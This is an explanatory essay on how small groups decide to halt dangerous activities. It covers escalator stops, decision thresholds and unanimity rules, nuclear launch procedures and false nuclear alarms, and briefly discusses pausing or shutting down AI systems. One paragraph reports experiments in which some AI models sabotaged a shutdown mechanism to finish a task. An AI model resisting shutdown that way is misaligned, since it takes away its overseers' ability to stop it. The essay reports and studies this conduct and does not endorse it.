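# How Reliably Small Groups Decide to Halt Something Dangerous Under Time Pressure

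## What is a halt decision, and how can a group get it wrong?

A halt decision is a decision to stop an activity that will continue unless someone acts. Examples include a signaller holding trains, a plant manager shutting down an overheating reactor, and a company interrupting the training of an AI model. The power to stop the activity often lies with a small group, such as a crew, a duty team, a board of directors or a few heads of government. The group must decide on incomplete evidence while the activity continues. Scholars have studied such decisions in nuclear strategy, voting theory, industrial safety and, more recently, AI governance.

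### Missed halts and false halts

A group can get a halt decision wrong in two ways. In a missed halt, the group fails to stop a dangerous activity or stops it too late. In a false halt, the group stops an activity that was not dangerous enough to justify stopping.

Both errors can occur even with the red emergency button beside an escalator. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of the power to interrupt machines, describes a missed halt at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, on 27 February 2026. Shortly before five in the morning, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator. The steps trapped him, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly, but none pressed the marked button, which any of them could have done without help or permission. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died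 ten days later.

A needless press can also do harm, because an emergency stop takes effect immediately and can injure people on the steps. Washington's transit authority therefore didn't publicize its buttons at first, fearing that pranksters would press them. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Boston's authority ran a publicity campaign after the Davis death, and when the same escalator trapped a second person that July, someone used the stop within about two minutes, though one quick rescue is little evidence that the campaign worked. Both authorities faced a general tradeoff, since a conspicuous, easy way to stop something makes missed halts rarer but false halts more common.

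Suppose an instrument reads 0 on average in safe conditions and 2 on average in danger, and single readings scatter around those averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the operators halt at any reading above 1, they miss about 16% of real dangers and halt in about 16% of safe cases. Lowering the threshold to 0 cuts the misses to about 2%, but they then halt in half of all safe cases. Raising it to 2 cuts the unnecessary halts to about 2%, but they then miss half of all real dangers. Moving the threshold lowers one error rate only by raising the other. Lowering both requires better evidence. If the two averages were 3 apart instead of 2, a threshold midway between them would bring both error rates down to about 7%.

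The right threshold for halting depends on how much harm each error does. If a false halt causes a loss *F*, a missed halt causes a loss *M*, and *p* is the probability of danger given the evidence, then the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F* from stopping and *pM* from carrying on. The group should therefore stop whenever *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a missed halt is 99 times as bad as a false one, the threshold is 1%, and 99 in 100 of the halts called at exactly that probability will be unnecessary.

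*F* is not always small. Perez explains that in a chemical plant, the running process keeps heat and pressure under control, and an abrupt halt can cause the release the operators wanted to avoid. On a railway, stopping one train affects the trains behind and around it.

### Who must agree, and what happens if they do not

A decision rule sets how many members must agree before the group acts, whether one, a majority, or all. Under a unanimity rule, any member can block action. The default is what happens if the group does not decide in time.

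The effect of a unanimity rule depends on the default, which is what happens if the group fails to agree. When three officers must all agree to launch a weapon, one refusal prevents the launch. But when three managers must all agree to stop a reactor that is overheating, the same rule allows one manager's refusal to let the danger continue.

James Winnefeld, a retired US admiral who once commanded North America's air defence, examines the decision to launch nuclear weapons in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019). A US president, who alone can order a launch, is warned of incoming missiles. The warning may be true or false, and the president may launch or not. A group deciding whether to halt something faces the same four combinations, with halting in place of launching.

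| What the group does | The warning is true | The warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to agree to launch | A real attack meets no immediate response | A close call |
| Agrees to launch | The intended response | A mistaken launch that nobody can recall |
| Fails to agree to stop | A missed halt | The activity rightly goes on |
| Agrees to stop | The halt averts the harm | A false halt |

Winnefeld also considers a failure to respond to a real attack a disaster, and requiring unanimity to launch makes that failure more likely even as it makes a mistaken launch less likely. Someone who thinks a mistaken launch is worse, because it is irreversible, can accept that tradeoff. With a halt, the reasoning usually runs the other way. People can generally restart what they stopped without cause, but they often cannot repair the damage that a missed halt allowed. Requiring unanimity to stop therefore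 guards against the error that is easier to fix.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general form of the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine several people who all want the common good and each estimate, with some random error, whether an initiative is worthwhile. If any one of them can go ahead alone, the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, and the initiative happens too often. In one version of their model, with a harmful initiative, the chance that somebody goes ahead reaches about one half with only four people. If everyone has to take part, the outcome depends on the most pessimistic estimate, and the initiative happens too rarely. They illustrate this with the Norse tale in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if all things weep for him, but one giantess refuses, so he is not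 released. When the initiative is a halt, letting any one member call it produces too many halts and requiring unanimity produces too few, even though no member of the group is selfish or foolish.

An older argument is much more favorable to unanimity. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) weigh two burdens that a decision rule places on each member. The first is the harm that others may do to the member through the group's action. It falls as more people have to agree, and reaches zero under unanimity because nobody consents to being harmed. The second is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises with the number required and climbs steeply near unanimity, where every member can hold out for better terms. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

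Requiring unanimity reduces a member's expected harm to zero only when the harm comes from the group's *action*. In a halt decision the harm comes from inaction, and a member who wants to stop can suffer it because one colleague said no. Buchanan and Tullock do count the agreements that a group never reaches, but they treat them as a cost of bargaining. For a group that must stop something dangerous, the harm from failing to agree can outweigh all the other costs combined.

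In *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, the political scientist Douglas Rae (1975) attacks the ideal of consensus on related grounds. He cites the observation that a government that does nothing has chosen a policy as surely as one that acts. He also quotes an example from Alexander Hamilton that is effectively a halt decision. A country is fighting a war alongside an ally and needs peace, but the ally wants to fight on. If peace requires broad agreement, the ally needs to bribe only a few people to keep the war going.

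Institutions can change a rule's default without changing the rest of the rule. Under the old world trade agreement, the GATT, governments could adopt a ruling in a trade dispute only by consensus, so the losing country could block the ruling against itself. The GATT's successor, the World Trade Organization, reversed the default. The WTO's *A unique contribution* explains that a ruling now takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Rae describes a similar rule in the work of the economist Knut Wicksell, which required unanimous consent for public spending to continue as well as to grow. A rule like this would stop a dangerous activity unless everyone agreed to continue, so disagreement would cause false halts instead of missed ones.

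Winnefeld's own proposal moves the default in the opposite direction. A president unsure about a warning could order a response that waits a few hours, then cancel it if the attack proved false. If the attack was real and the president died, the response would go ahead. This eases the pressure at the moment of warning but creates a new halt decision. Winnefeld concedes that after a false warning and a launch order, the command system might fail, or the president might be incapacitated with no successor at hand, and nobody would cancel. He gives no figures but considers the odds of this minuscule compared with the likelihood that a president will be uncertain in those minutes, which he had observed in many exercises.

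### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the first sign of danger and the last moment at which a halt still helps. The group can deliberate for only part of that time, because someone must first detect the sign, confirm that the danger is real and convene the people who decide. After the decision, someone must transmit the order and others must carry it out. Winnefeld describes a similar sequence for a nuclear alert, with extra steps such as verifying the president's identity and finding advisers who may be hard to reach, and says it may all have to fit into a few minutes.

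In an invented example, a reaction in a chemical plant begins to overheat at two in the morning. After forty minutes, a shutdown can no longer prevent an explosion. Company rules require three managers to agree before anyone stops the plant.

| Step | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | The temperature drifts upwards until an operator notices | 6 |
| Confirming | The operator checks another sensor and sends a technician to look | 8 |
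| Convening | The operator telephones three managers and explains the readings | 9 |
| Deciding | The managers discuss the matter and agree | 3 |
| Transmitting | The control room receives the order and checks that it is genuine | 2 |
| Carrying out | The crew brings the plant down in a safe order | 12 |

The managers have three of the forty minutes, and only if everything else goes to plan. A telephone that rings unanswered for three minutes would use up all of that time. In a real emergency, they also would not know the exact deadline.

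Each way to find more time has a drawback. Skipping the confirmation frees eight minutes but lets more false alarms through. Letting the operator order the shutdown alone would also free the time for convening and transmitting, which would give the operator fourteen minutes to think but no second opinion. Real plants seldom leave the decision to three tired managers. Perez notes that they have automatic systems that begin a shutdown when a measured condition crosses a threshold. A condition fixed in advance like this is called a trigger, and it lets the group deliberate when there is no hurry.

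*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a hypothetical single project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It describes pausing one training run as technically simple, with delay coming from the need for permission. It proposes giving stop authority, the recognised right to order a halt, to whoever sees the danger, however junior. The concern then goes up the chain of command, and the board has the final say on whether training resumes. The paper acknowledges that whether this would be fast enough depends on how quickly a loss of control would unfold.

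### Judgement, timing and obedience

A group's reliability depends on whether it judges correctly, whether it decides in time, and whether people and machines carry out its order. It needs all three to stop a real danger. Suppose it recognises a real danger 90% of the time, decides in time in 90% of those cases, and has its order carried out 90% of the time when it does. It then stops only 73% of real dangers.

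When the alarm is false, delay and disobedience help, because they prevent a needless halt that bad judgement would have caused. An organisation that is slow to decide can therefore have a good record as long as its alarms are false. Evidence about one kind of reliability is also a poor guide to the others. If volunteers read a file and vote without time pressure, we can learn something about their judgement, but not whether a control room would obey them.

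Whether a halt order takes effect depends partly on the equipment that carries it out. Perez reports that in 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant, built to reprogram the safety controllers, the devices meant to bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it shut the plant down by accident. With AI, the system itself may also work against the order. Perez reviews experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. He also stresses that the situations in such studies are stylised, that models often treat them as possible tests, and that nobody has measured how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. A model's output takes effect only through the conventional software that runs it, so whoever controls that software can still revoke the model's access to accounts or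 cut its connection.

### One system or a whole field

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three conditions for successfully switching off one running system: people must identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt those components without creating a greater hazard. These conditions may well all hold for a model on a company's own servers, but they become harder to meet once an AI system acts through other firms' tools and cloud services. Perez points out that the developer, the business using the system and the infrastructure operator can then each stop only part of it.

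A joint halt of AI development by rival companies or states has to last, and it has to cover systems that do not yet exist. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats such a halt separately from emergency shutdown. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a possible cause of human extinction. They distinguish restrictions on training, the computation that produces a model, from restrictions on post-training, which modifies a finished model, and on inference, which is running the model. A ban on training comes too late for dangerous models that already exist, so the authorities have to control inference for those. To enforce either restriction, they need to know where the specialised chips are and what they are being used for. In ratings they call preliminary, Barnett and colleagues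 judge that the tracking of chip shipments is technically ready now, but that chips able to prove their own location remotely lack even a working prototype.

A joint halt also comes close to requiring unanimity, even without a written rule, since a single capable developer that carries on can defeat the purpose. Barnett and colleagues think, though, that one state could, as a last resort, impose a stop on the production of new chips by itself. The group may have months or years instead of minutes, but it has to spend much of that time building the means of control. In their "Last-minute Wake-up" plan, world leaders act only after AI has done substantial harm. An emergency response comes first, followed by worldwide monitoring of computing, so the quick halt has to hold long enough for governments to organise the slow one.

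## How do nuclear launch procedures get people to act together within minutes?

A warning may have to pass from a satellite to a president, and a launch order from the president to crews in silos and submarines, in less than half an hour. A launch decision is the reverse of a halt decision, since nothing happens unless people agree to act. But as in an urgent halt, several people who cannot meet must settle on one decision and carry it out before a deadline.

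Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the US standard as "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a launch the president orders, and must never launch by accident or without the president's authority. The United States pursues the first aim by leaving the decision to one person, and the second by requiring at least two people for the physical steps.

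### From warning to launch

*Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) reconstructs the US launch sequence minute by minute. Blair was a Minuteman missile launch officer in the 1970s and later a researcher at Princeton. His timeline assumes that Russia has fired land-based missiles, which take about thirty minutes to arrive, and that the president wants the option of firing before they land, known as launch on warning.

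| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens | Whose agreement the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' hot exhaust | Nobody's |
| 4 | Early-warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | The teams must give a rating |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff alert the president and dial in advisers | Nobody's |
| 9–10 | A Pentagon duty officer briefs the president on the threat and the options | Nobody's |
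| 10–17 | Ground radars pick up the missiles while the president deliberates | Nobody's |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and gives an identifying code | The president's alone |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room sends the order to the crews | The war room checks identity only |
| 20–22 | Missile crews check the order, unlock the missiles and send the launch signals | Both officers in a crew |
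| 22–27 | The missiles leave their silos | Nobody's |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode | |

On this timeline, the president gets a briefing of about one minute and then has six or seven minutes to think. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) puts the time at less than ten minutes, but that includes absorbing the information and reviewing the options. *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017), from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons, gives a figure of roughly ten minutes. Missiles fired from submarines in their usual patrol areas would arrive in about half the time, leaving even less time to decide.

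Satellites detect the launch itself, and radars provide a second kind of evidence by detecting objects in flight. The radars pick up the missiles between minutes 10 and 15, after the duty officer has briefed the president and recommended a response. Anyone who waited for both kinds of evidence before deliberating could lose most of the available time.

The briefing takes place on an emergency conference call. About a dozen senior people may join, including the vice president, the secretaries of defense and state, the national security adviser and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The president doesn't have to wait for their advice. Blair says that some fail to join in time, both in exercises and in real events, and that those who do only listen unless the president asks for their views.

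The sequence is fast mainly because people made most of the decisions long before it starts. Planners have chosen the targets and grouped them into options. A military aide who stays near the president carries those options in a briefcase known as the football. During the call, the aide shows the president cards with the basic details of each option. The president picks one and proves his identity with a code from a card called the biscuit. The order is about half the length of a tweet. The crews then work through a checklist.

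Deciding so much in advance leaves little room for anything the planners did not foresee. Officers who play the president in exercises complain that the process pushes them to decide too early, with too little information. Blair also reports a retired general's account of an exercise in which President Carter himself reacted angrily to a limited Soviet strike and ordered a massive response that would almost certainly have provoked an all-out attack.

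The exact timings are somewhat uncertain because the procedure is classified, Blair was a committed critic of it, and public accounts differ on details. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the order passes through Strategic Command, the military headquarters for nuclear forces, while Blair says the war room sends it directly to the crews.

### One person decides

Presidential control of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the military. In August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, US forces planned to drop a third atomic bomb on 19 August. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) recounts that when President Truman learned of this, he told military leaders not to use another without his explicit approval. Once Soviet missiles could arrive within half an hour, planners began removing anything that might slow the president down, and presidential control came to mean that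 one person could start a launch.

In 1962 President Kennedy asked his military advisers in writing whether he could order an immediate nuclear strike without first consulting the secretary of defense or the Joint Chiefs, and they told him that he could. The president still doesn't need agreement from advisers or Congress, and the secretary of defense has no formal part in confirming an order.

Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order. Insinna (2017) reported in *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order* that General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said he would respond to one by offering the president alternatives. It is unclear what would happen if the president insisted. Singh (2018) points out in *Unchecked and Unbalanced?* that the president can dismiss anyone who obstructs a launch. At a Senate hearing Singh describes, a senator asked General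 Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, what would follow if a president ignored a lawyer's advice that an order was illegal. Kehler called it a "very interesting constitutional situation".

Officials have tried to add an informal check at least once. In 1974, when President Nixon was drinking heavily during the Watergate scandal, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the Joint Chiefs to bring any emergency order from Nixon to him or to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger first. Schlesinger had no legal authority to do this, and the check was never tested because no such order came. A similar story spread in April 2026, when a former CIA officer said a senior general had resisted a nuclear directive from President Trump. The International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* found no corroboration, and the White House called the claim false.

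### Two keys and five capsules

The president has the legal authority to order a launch but cannot physically carry one out. Lewis and Tertrais (2019) center their comparison of nuclear states on this distinction in *Pressing the Button*. The two-person rule splits up the ability to launch so that people far below the president can't use the weapons on their own.

In the United States, the two-man rule covers maintenance as well as launch. According to an Air Force instruction cited in *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018), it is meant to stop anyone working alone from mishandling a nuclear weapon or doing anything unauthorised to it. In missile silos, the equipment enforces the rule. Two officers must turn two keys at nearly the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Lewis and Tertrais describe other versions, in which two people each hold half of a code,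 a second official must verify every order, or a state runs separate chains of command for missiles and warheads.

The United States has about 400 deployed Minuteman III missiles in silos, and their crews work under a further rule. Each squadron has fifty missiles and five underground launch centres, or capsules, with two officers on duty in each. Public histories describe the launch procedure as a vote, which a capsule casts when both its officers turn their keys. Votes from two capsules launch the missiles. A single vote starts a timer, and until it runs out, any other capsule can send a command that holds up the launch. If none does, the missiles launch when the timer runs out.

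Both officers in a capsule must agree before it can vote to launch. Two votes from the squadron's five capsules are enough, so a launch can go ahead even if three crews refuse or are dead. If only one capsule votes, a delay begins in which any other crew can stop the launch. This delay serves as a halt procedure, but the launch goes ahead if no crew intervenes, because the designers had to allow for a war in which only one crew survived. The equipment responds the same way whether the other crews are dead or have failed to notice the vote.

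Coded locks add a barrier that crews cannot remove by agreeing among themselves. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish authentication codes, which prove that an order is genuine, from enabling codes, which unlock the weapon. Crews keep authentication codes in a safe and compare them with the message. The enabling codes arrive with the order, so officers who conspired to launch without an order could not unlock the missiles.

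The locks don't guarantee that the order came from the president. Blair explains that the launch codes have always been in military hands, at command posts spread across the forces, and that crews have no way of knowing who authorised a message with valid codes. In 1973, an emergency message ordered his crew in Montana to prepare to fire. He and his partner took out their keys and codes, strapped themselves into their chairs and waited. They didn't know that Nixon had gone to bed and that a group of officials had ordered the alert without him. Blair also knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly sent a practice launch order as a real one.

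Submarine crews also receive unlock codes with the order, but they have more time. Their first missiles would leave 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when Russian warheads would already be exploding. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, so their captains don't have to fire before the attack arrives. Lewis and Tertrais cite reports that the Navy expects captains to make contact if a launch order comes unexpectedly, and at least one captain has said that in peacetime he would insist on confirmation and a reason. A silo crew trained to launch within two minutes has far less opportunity to ask for either.

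### How dependable are the crews?

The Defense Department screens people who work with nuclear weapons, including the officers who turn the launch keys, through its Personnel Reliability Program. The program does not cover the president, who gives the launch order. Before assigning someone to nuclear duties, officials review the person's security background, medical and psychological history, use of alcohol and drugs, and conduct on the job. Afterwards, members must report their own problems, supervisors and colleagues must report any they notice, and a commander can suspend someone from nuclear duties at short notice.

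Training then makes the procedure automatic. Blair says a typical launch officer performs hundreds of mock launches over several years, and that he and his partner could carry out a launch on warning by heart within one to two minutes of receiving the order. At the end of their training, they signed a statement that they were willing to launch without reservation.

Written exams are supposed to show that officers know the procedures. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to a monthly proficiency test, some by text message. Investigators found the cheating during a drug investigation. The Air Force first implicated 34 officers for cheating or for knowing about it and keeping quiet. Within about two weeks the number had grown to 92, nearly half of the base's roughly 190 launch officers and almost a fifth of the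 roughly 500 in the whole missile force. In March the Air Force removed nine commanders, and the missile wing's commander resigned.

The pass mark was 90%, but Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that officers felt they had to score 100% because commanders used the results to decide promotions. That pressure made the exam much less useful as a measure of what crews knew. Air Force leaders cited simulator tests and outside inspections as evidence that the force was still reliable, and sharing answers does not prove that an officer couldn't launch a missile. But the cheating exposes a weakness in the two-person rule, which guards against one unreliable person and offers little added protection if both officers in a capsule have learned to cover for each other.

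Drills provide good evidence about how long a crew takes to check a message and how often someone enters a wrong digit. Blair notes that one wrong digit could switch war plans and send missiles to Moscow instead of a remote part of Siberia. Drills provide much weaker evidence about whether people would obey a real order. Officers in a simulator know that nobody will die, and the screening and the signed statement weed out those who admit to doubts. The war games in Blair's time also assumed that communications would keep working during a nuclear war, which he and his colleagues did not believe. The 1973 alert is somewhat better evidence, since the crews thought it was real and prepared to fire, but nobody told them to turn the keys.

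### Who must consent in other nuclear states

In 2017, the Union of Concerned Scientists compared launch authority in all nine nuclear states. The table gives its findings for five of them. Much of the information comes from interviews and old documents.

| State | Who can order a launch | Who else may have to agree | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | The president | The defence minister and the chief of the general staff | Whether one of their three command briefcases is enough, or an order needs all three |
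| United Kingdom | The prime minister | Nobody formally | Whether the chief of the defence staff could block an order in practice |
| France | The president | Nobody, though two military chiefs advise and authenticate | Public evidence rests largely on decrees and a 2007 study |
| India | A Political Council chaired by the prime minister | Possibly the other ministers on the council | How the council decides, and whether the prime minister has the final say |
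| Pakistan | The National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister | Its civilian and military members, by consensus or at least a majority | Whether the military would really make the decision |

Russia is the hardest to classify. In Soviet times, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff were supposed to form a "permission command" together. The Russian arms specialist Pavel Podvig told the Union of Concerned Scientists that the system still puts extra people and steps in the way of a first strike, but Lewis and Tertrais group Russia with France and the United States as countries where one person largely makes the decision.

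Formal rules can also be misleading about who could stop an order in practice. Lord Guthrie, a former chief of Britain's defence staff, said in 2008 that if a prime minister had gone mad, the chief would make sure nobody obeyed the order. Blair disagreed because, as he understood it, the order goes from the prime minister through a communications centre to the submarines, which gives the chief little chance to intervene. In India, by contrast, the national security adviser has no recognised veto but might be able to delay an order, because it passes through the adviser on its way to the forces.

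Pakistan's arrangements have changed since the comparison. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 made the army chief head of all the armed forces and created a new post of strategic forces commander, filled by an army officer. The changes strengthen the army's position but don't settle who would decide in a crisis.

The Union of Concerned Scientists attributes much of the variation among states to time pressure. In 2017 only the United States and Russia had the early-warning systems needed to launch on warning. The other states expected to respond after an attack, if at all, so they had time for a slower decision involving more people.

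### Proposals to require more consent

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How to Limit the President's Single-handed Authority* (2019) proposes that the war room send a launch order only after two other high officials confirm it. Each would say yes or no to the option the president had chosen, and either could refuse because the order was illegal, the president seemed unfit to give it, or a launch seemed unwise. The two would normally be the next people in the line of succession, starting with the vice president and the speaker of the House of Representatives. The emergency agency FEMA already tracks these officials and can reach them quickly. The president can dismiss a cabinet secretary but not the first three people in the line.

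A president with six minutes to decide might not have time to consult two more people. The group replies that if FEMA could not reach them quickly after an attack, the president could decide with one other official, or alone. This would preserve the ability to respond, but it could remove the check during a sudden warning, when a mistaken launch is most likely. Someone would also have to decide how long to keep calling.

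Blair argues that even if all three officials were on the line, they would have the same few minutes and the same incomplete information as the president. They would also rely on the same sensors and briefing, so the same error could mislead them all. How much an extra approver helps depends on how independently that person judges. Blair would therefore abolish launch on warning and require added consent only for first use (a nuclear strike on a country that has not used nuclear weapons), when there is usually time to deliberate.

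Giving up launch on warning requires confidence that the United States could still respond later. The Union of Concerned Scientists thinks it could, because submarines would survive and could fire hours or days after an attack. Blair agrees that the submarines would survive, but he thinks the communications needed to command them would probably collapse within minutes or hours. In his view, a president can safely take longer to decide only if those communications will last. He wants the government to double its annual spending on them to about $8 billion.

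Singh objects to requiring congressional approval for first use mainly because it could weaken deterrence. One chamber might agree and the other refuse, and an adversary might attack while they argued. He also doubts that Congress can constitutionally direct how a president uses weapons it has already funded. He prefers to require agreement within the executive branch, with the defense secretary confirming that the order came from the president and the attorney general confirming that it was legal. But the president could fire both of them, which is why the Union of Concerned Scientists favours elected officials.

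Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries regard countries that decide collectively as less likely to retaliate. That answers part of Singh's case, although there are only a few such countries and none has ever had to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Lewis and Tertrais would require only that the president consult the vice president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs when there is time, without giving any of them a veto.

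The war with Iran has revived the debate. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, argue that the war has increased the danger of an unwise nuclear order. *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, calls for consultation with senior cabinet members and legislators. A bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in January 2025 would forbid first use of nuclear weapons unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The bill has not moved beyond committee, according to congress.wiki's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025).

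Representative Scott Peters proposed a narrower check in June 2025. U.S. Congress' *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (2025) would, with some exceptions, bar funding for a first strike unless the defense secretary had written to congressional leaders within the seven days before it. The secretary would have to certify that the order was valid and legal, according to Office of Rep. Scott Peters' *Rep. Peters Introduces Bill to Limit the President’s Authority* (2025). The bill would not affect retaliation.

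Neither bill has changed the launch procedure, and the president still chooses alone among the nuclear options. The annual defence bill, to which Congress could attach such a limit, has also stalled. *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, in War on the Rocks, reports that the House passed its version in July 2026, that Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in protest at the Iran war, and that Congress adjourned at the end of September until after the midterm elections. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is giving the president more nuclear options, according to testimony by its undersecretary Elbridge Colby, published in Klippenstein (2026), *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*.

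## What did people do when the nuclear warning was false?

Early-warning systems have repeatedly reported nuclear attacks that were not happening. The table covers six of the best-documented incidents. In four, a warning system reported missiles. On the Soviet submarine B-59, officers mistook American signals for an attack. In Hawaii, a state agency sent the public a false alert and then had to withdraw it. The evidence is uneven because US officials left memos and logs, while accounts of the Soviet cases rest mostly on memoirs and interviews.

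| Incident | What the warning showed | Who had to decide, and how fast | What the procedure called for | What they did | Why they doubted the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-59, 27 October 1962 | Explosions near the hull, then gunfire and blinding lights at the surface | The captain, with two other senior officers aboard; at the surface, seconds to minutes | Accounts of the rule for the nuclear torpedo conflict | Surfaced and held fire | The gunfire was missing them, and a US ship was signalling |
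| Training tape, 9 November 1979 | An all-out Soviet missile attack | Senior officers in conference, then the president; under ten minutes | Alert the forces, confer and check the sensors | Alerted missile and bomber crews, then stood down | After six minutes, satellites had not confirmed any launch |
| Faulty chip, 3 and 6 June 1980 | Missile counts that jumped about | As in 1979 | As in 1979 | Bomber crews started their engines, then stood down | The numbers made no sense, and no further signs of attack appeared |
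| Petrov's shift, 26 September 1983 | One US missile, then several more | The duty officer, then the commands above him; a few minutes | Report what the system showed, for others to assess | Reported a false alarm | Too few missiles, no visual confirmation and a new, unreliable system |
| Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995 | One large rocket rising from northern Norway | Russian warning officers, and possibly the president; a few minutes | Assess the alarm and, if it seemed real, call the leadership | Declared a false alarm | By one account, satellites saw no launches from US missile fields |
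| Hawaii, 13 January 2018 | A public alert of an incoming missile | Staff of the state emergency agency; about twenty minutes if the missile had been real | No procedure existed for correcting a false alert | Sent a correction after 38 minutes | They soon learned that the alert came from a drill |

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, a full-scale Soviet attack appeared on the displays at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missiles. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape into a computer that was handling live data. Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) explains that the pattern matched an attack meant to destroy command centres, bombers and missiles. It also appeared on more than one set of screens, so it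 didn't look like a local glitch.

NORAD's system automatically sent its warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to a memo to President Carter published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. All the centres were receiving the same false data, so their agreement was not evidence of an attack. This was a common-cause error, in which one fault misleads several people at once.

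Independent data showed that the warning was false. Senior officials met to assess the threat, and when satellites had not confirmed the attack after six minutes, they decided that no immediate action was needed. By then missile crews were on their highest alert, bombers were preparing for takeoff, and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without him. Commanders could reverse all these steps, so they did not need to be sure about the warning before taking them.

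A well-known story about this alarm may be wrong. Unredacted (2012), the archive's blog, reprints a passage in which Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at three in the morning and told of some 250 Soviet missiles. In the usual version, Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when he got another call saying the alarm was false. But notes that his military assistant, William Odom, took at the time cast doubt on whether the call happened as Brzezinski described it. Brzezinski may have combined two incidents, as the alarm of 3 June 1980 did come in the early morning.

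A failed computer chip caused that alarm and another three days later. According to The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified files, the displays on 3 June showed 2 incoming missiles, then 0, then 200, which made operators suspicious. Officials still held a threat assessment conference, and bomber crews started their engines. On 6 June the computers produced almost identical data. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), staff handled this alarm without such a conference. Some bomber crews started their engines again, but the command aircraft did not move.

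The second response was reasonable after the events of 3 June, but people who grow used to false alarms may be slower to believe a real one. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, had written after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him. The defense secretary was more confident. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), he told Carter to be prepared for another false alert but said that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis.

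### Petrov and the Soviet chain of command

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system had formally entered service only nine months earlier. Its computer reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But operators could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, and it did not confirm a launch. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, although he could not yet be sure.

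*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes Petrov's other reasons for doubting the warning. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely even at a tense time, he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, and he knew the new system was prone to error. Investigators later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

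The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the outcome depended on Petrov. The system had passed its checks, so procedure called for him to report an attack, and a different officer might have done so. Podvig thinks the danger was smaller. The first alarm had apparently gone automatically to the General Staff, where such alarms arrived fairly regularly. He finds no evidence that anyone there was preparing to treat this one as real.

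Soviet officers had caught a convincing false alarm before. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the system in training mode to show it to a visiting party official. He had not told his superiors, and an apparent attack from China appeared at every higher command centre. The alarm reached the General Staff, but officers at the army command centre, a lower level, called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

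Even if Soviet leaders had believed the 1983 warning, they would not normally have launched at once. Soviet planners had considered launch on warning and chosen instead to absorb an attack and then retaliate. After an alarm, the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff would probably confer by telephone. If they agreed, they could send a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. They would then wait for confirmation, usually nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before deciding whether to launch. This procedure let them respond to a doubtful warning without committing to a launch. But the preliminary command also created a risk, because it authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if the post detected explosions and established that the leadership was gone.

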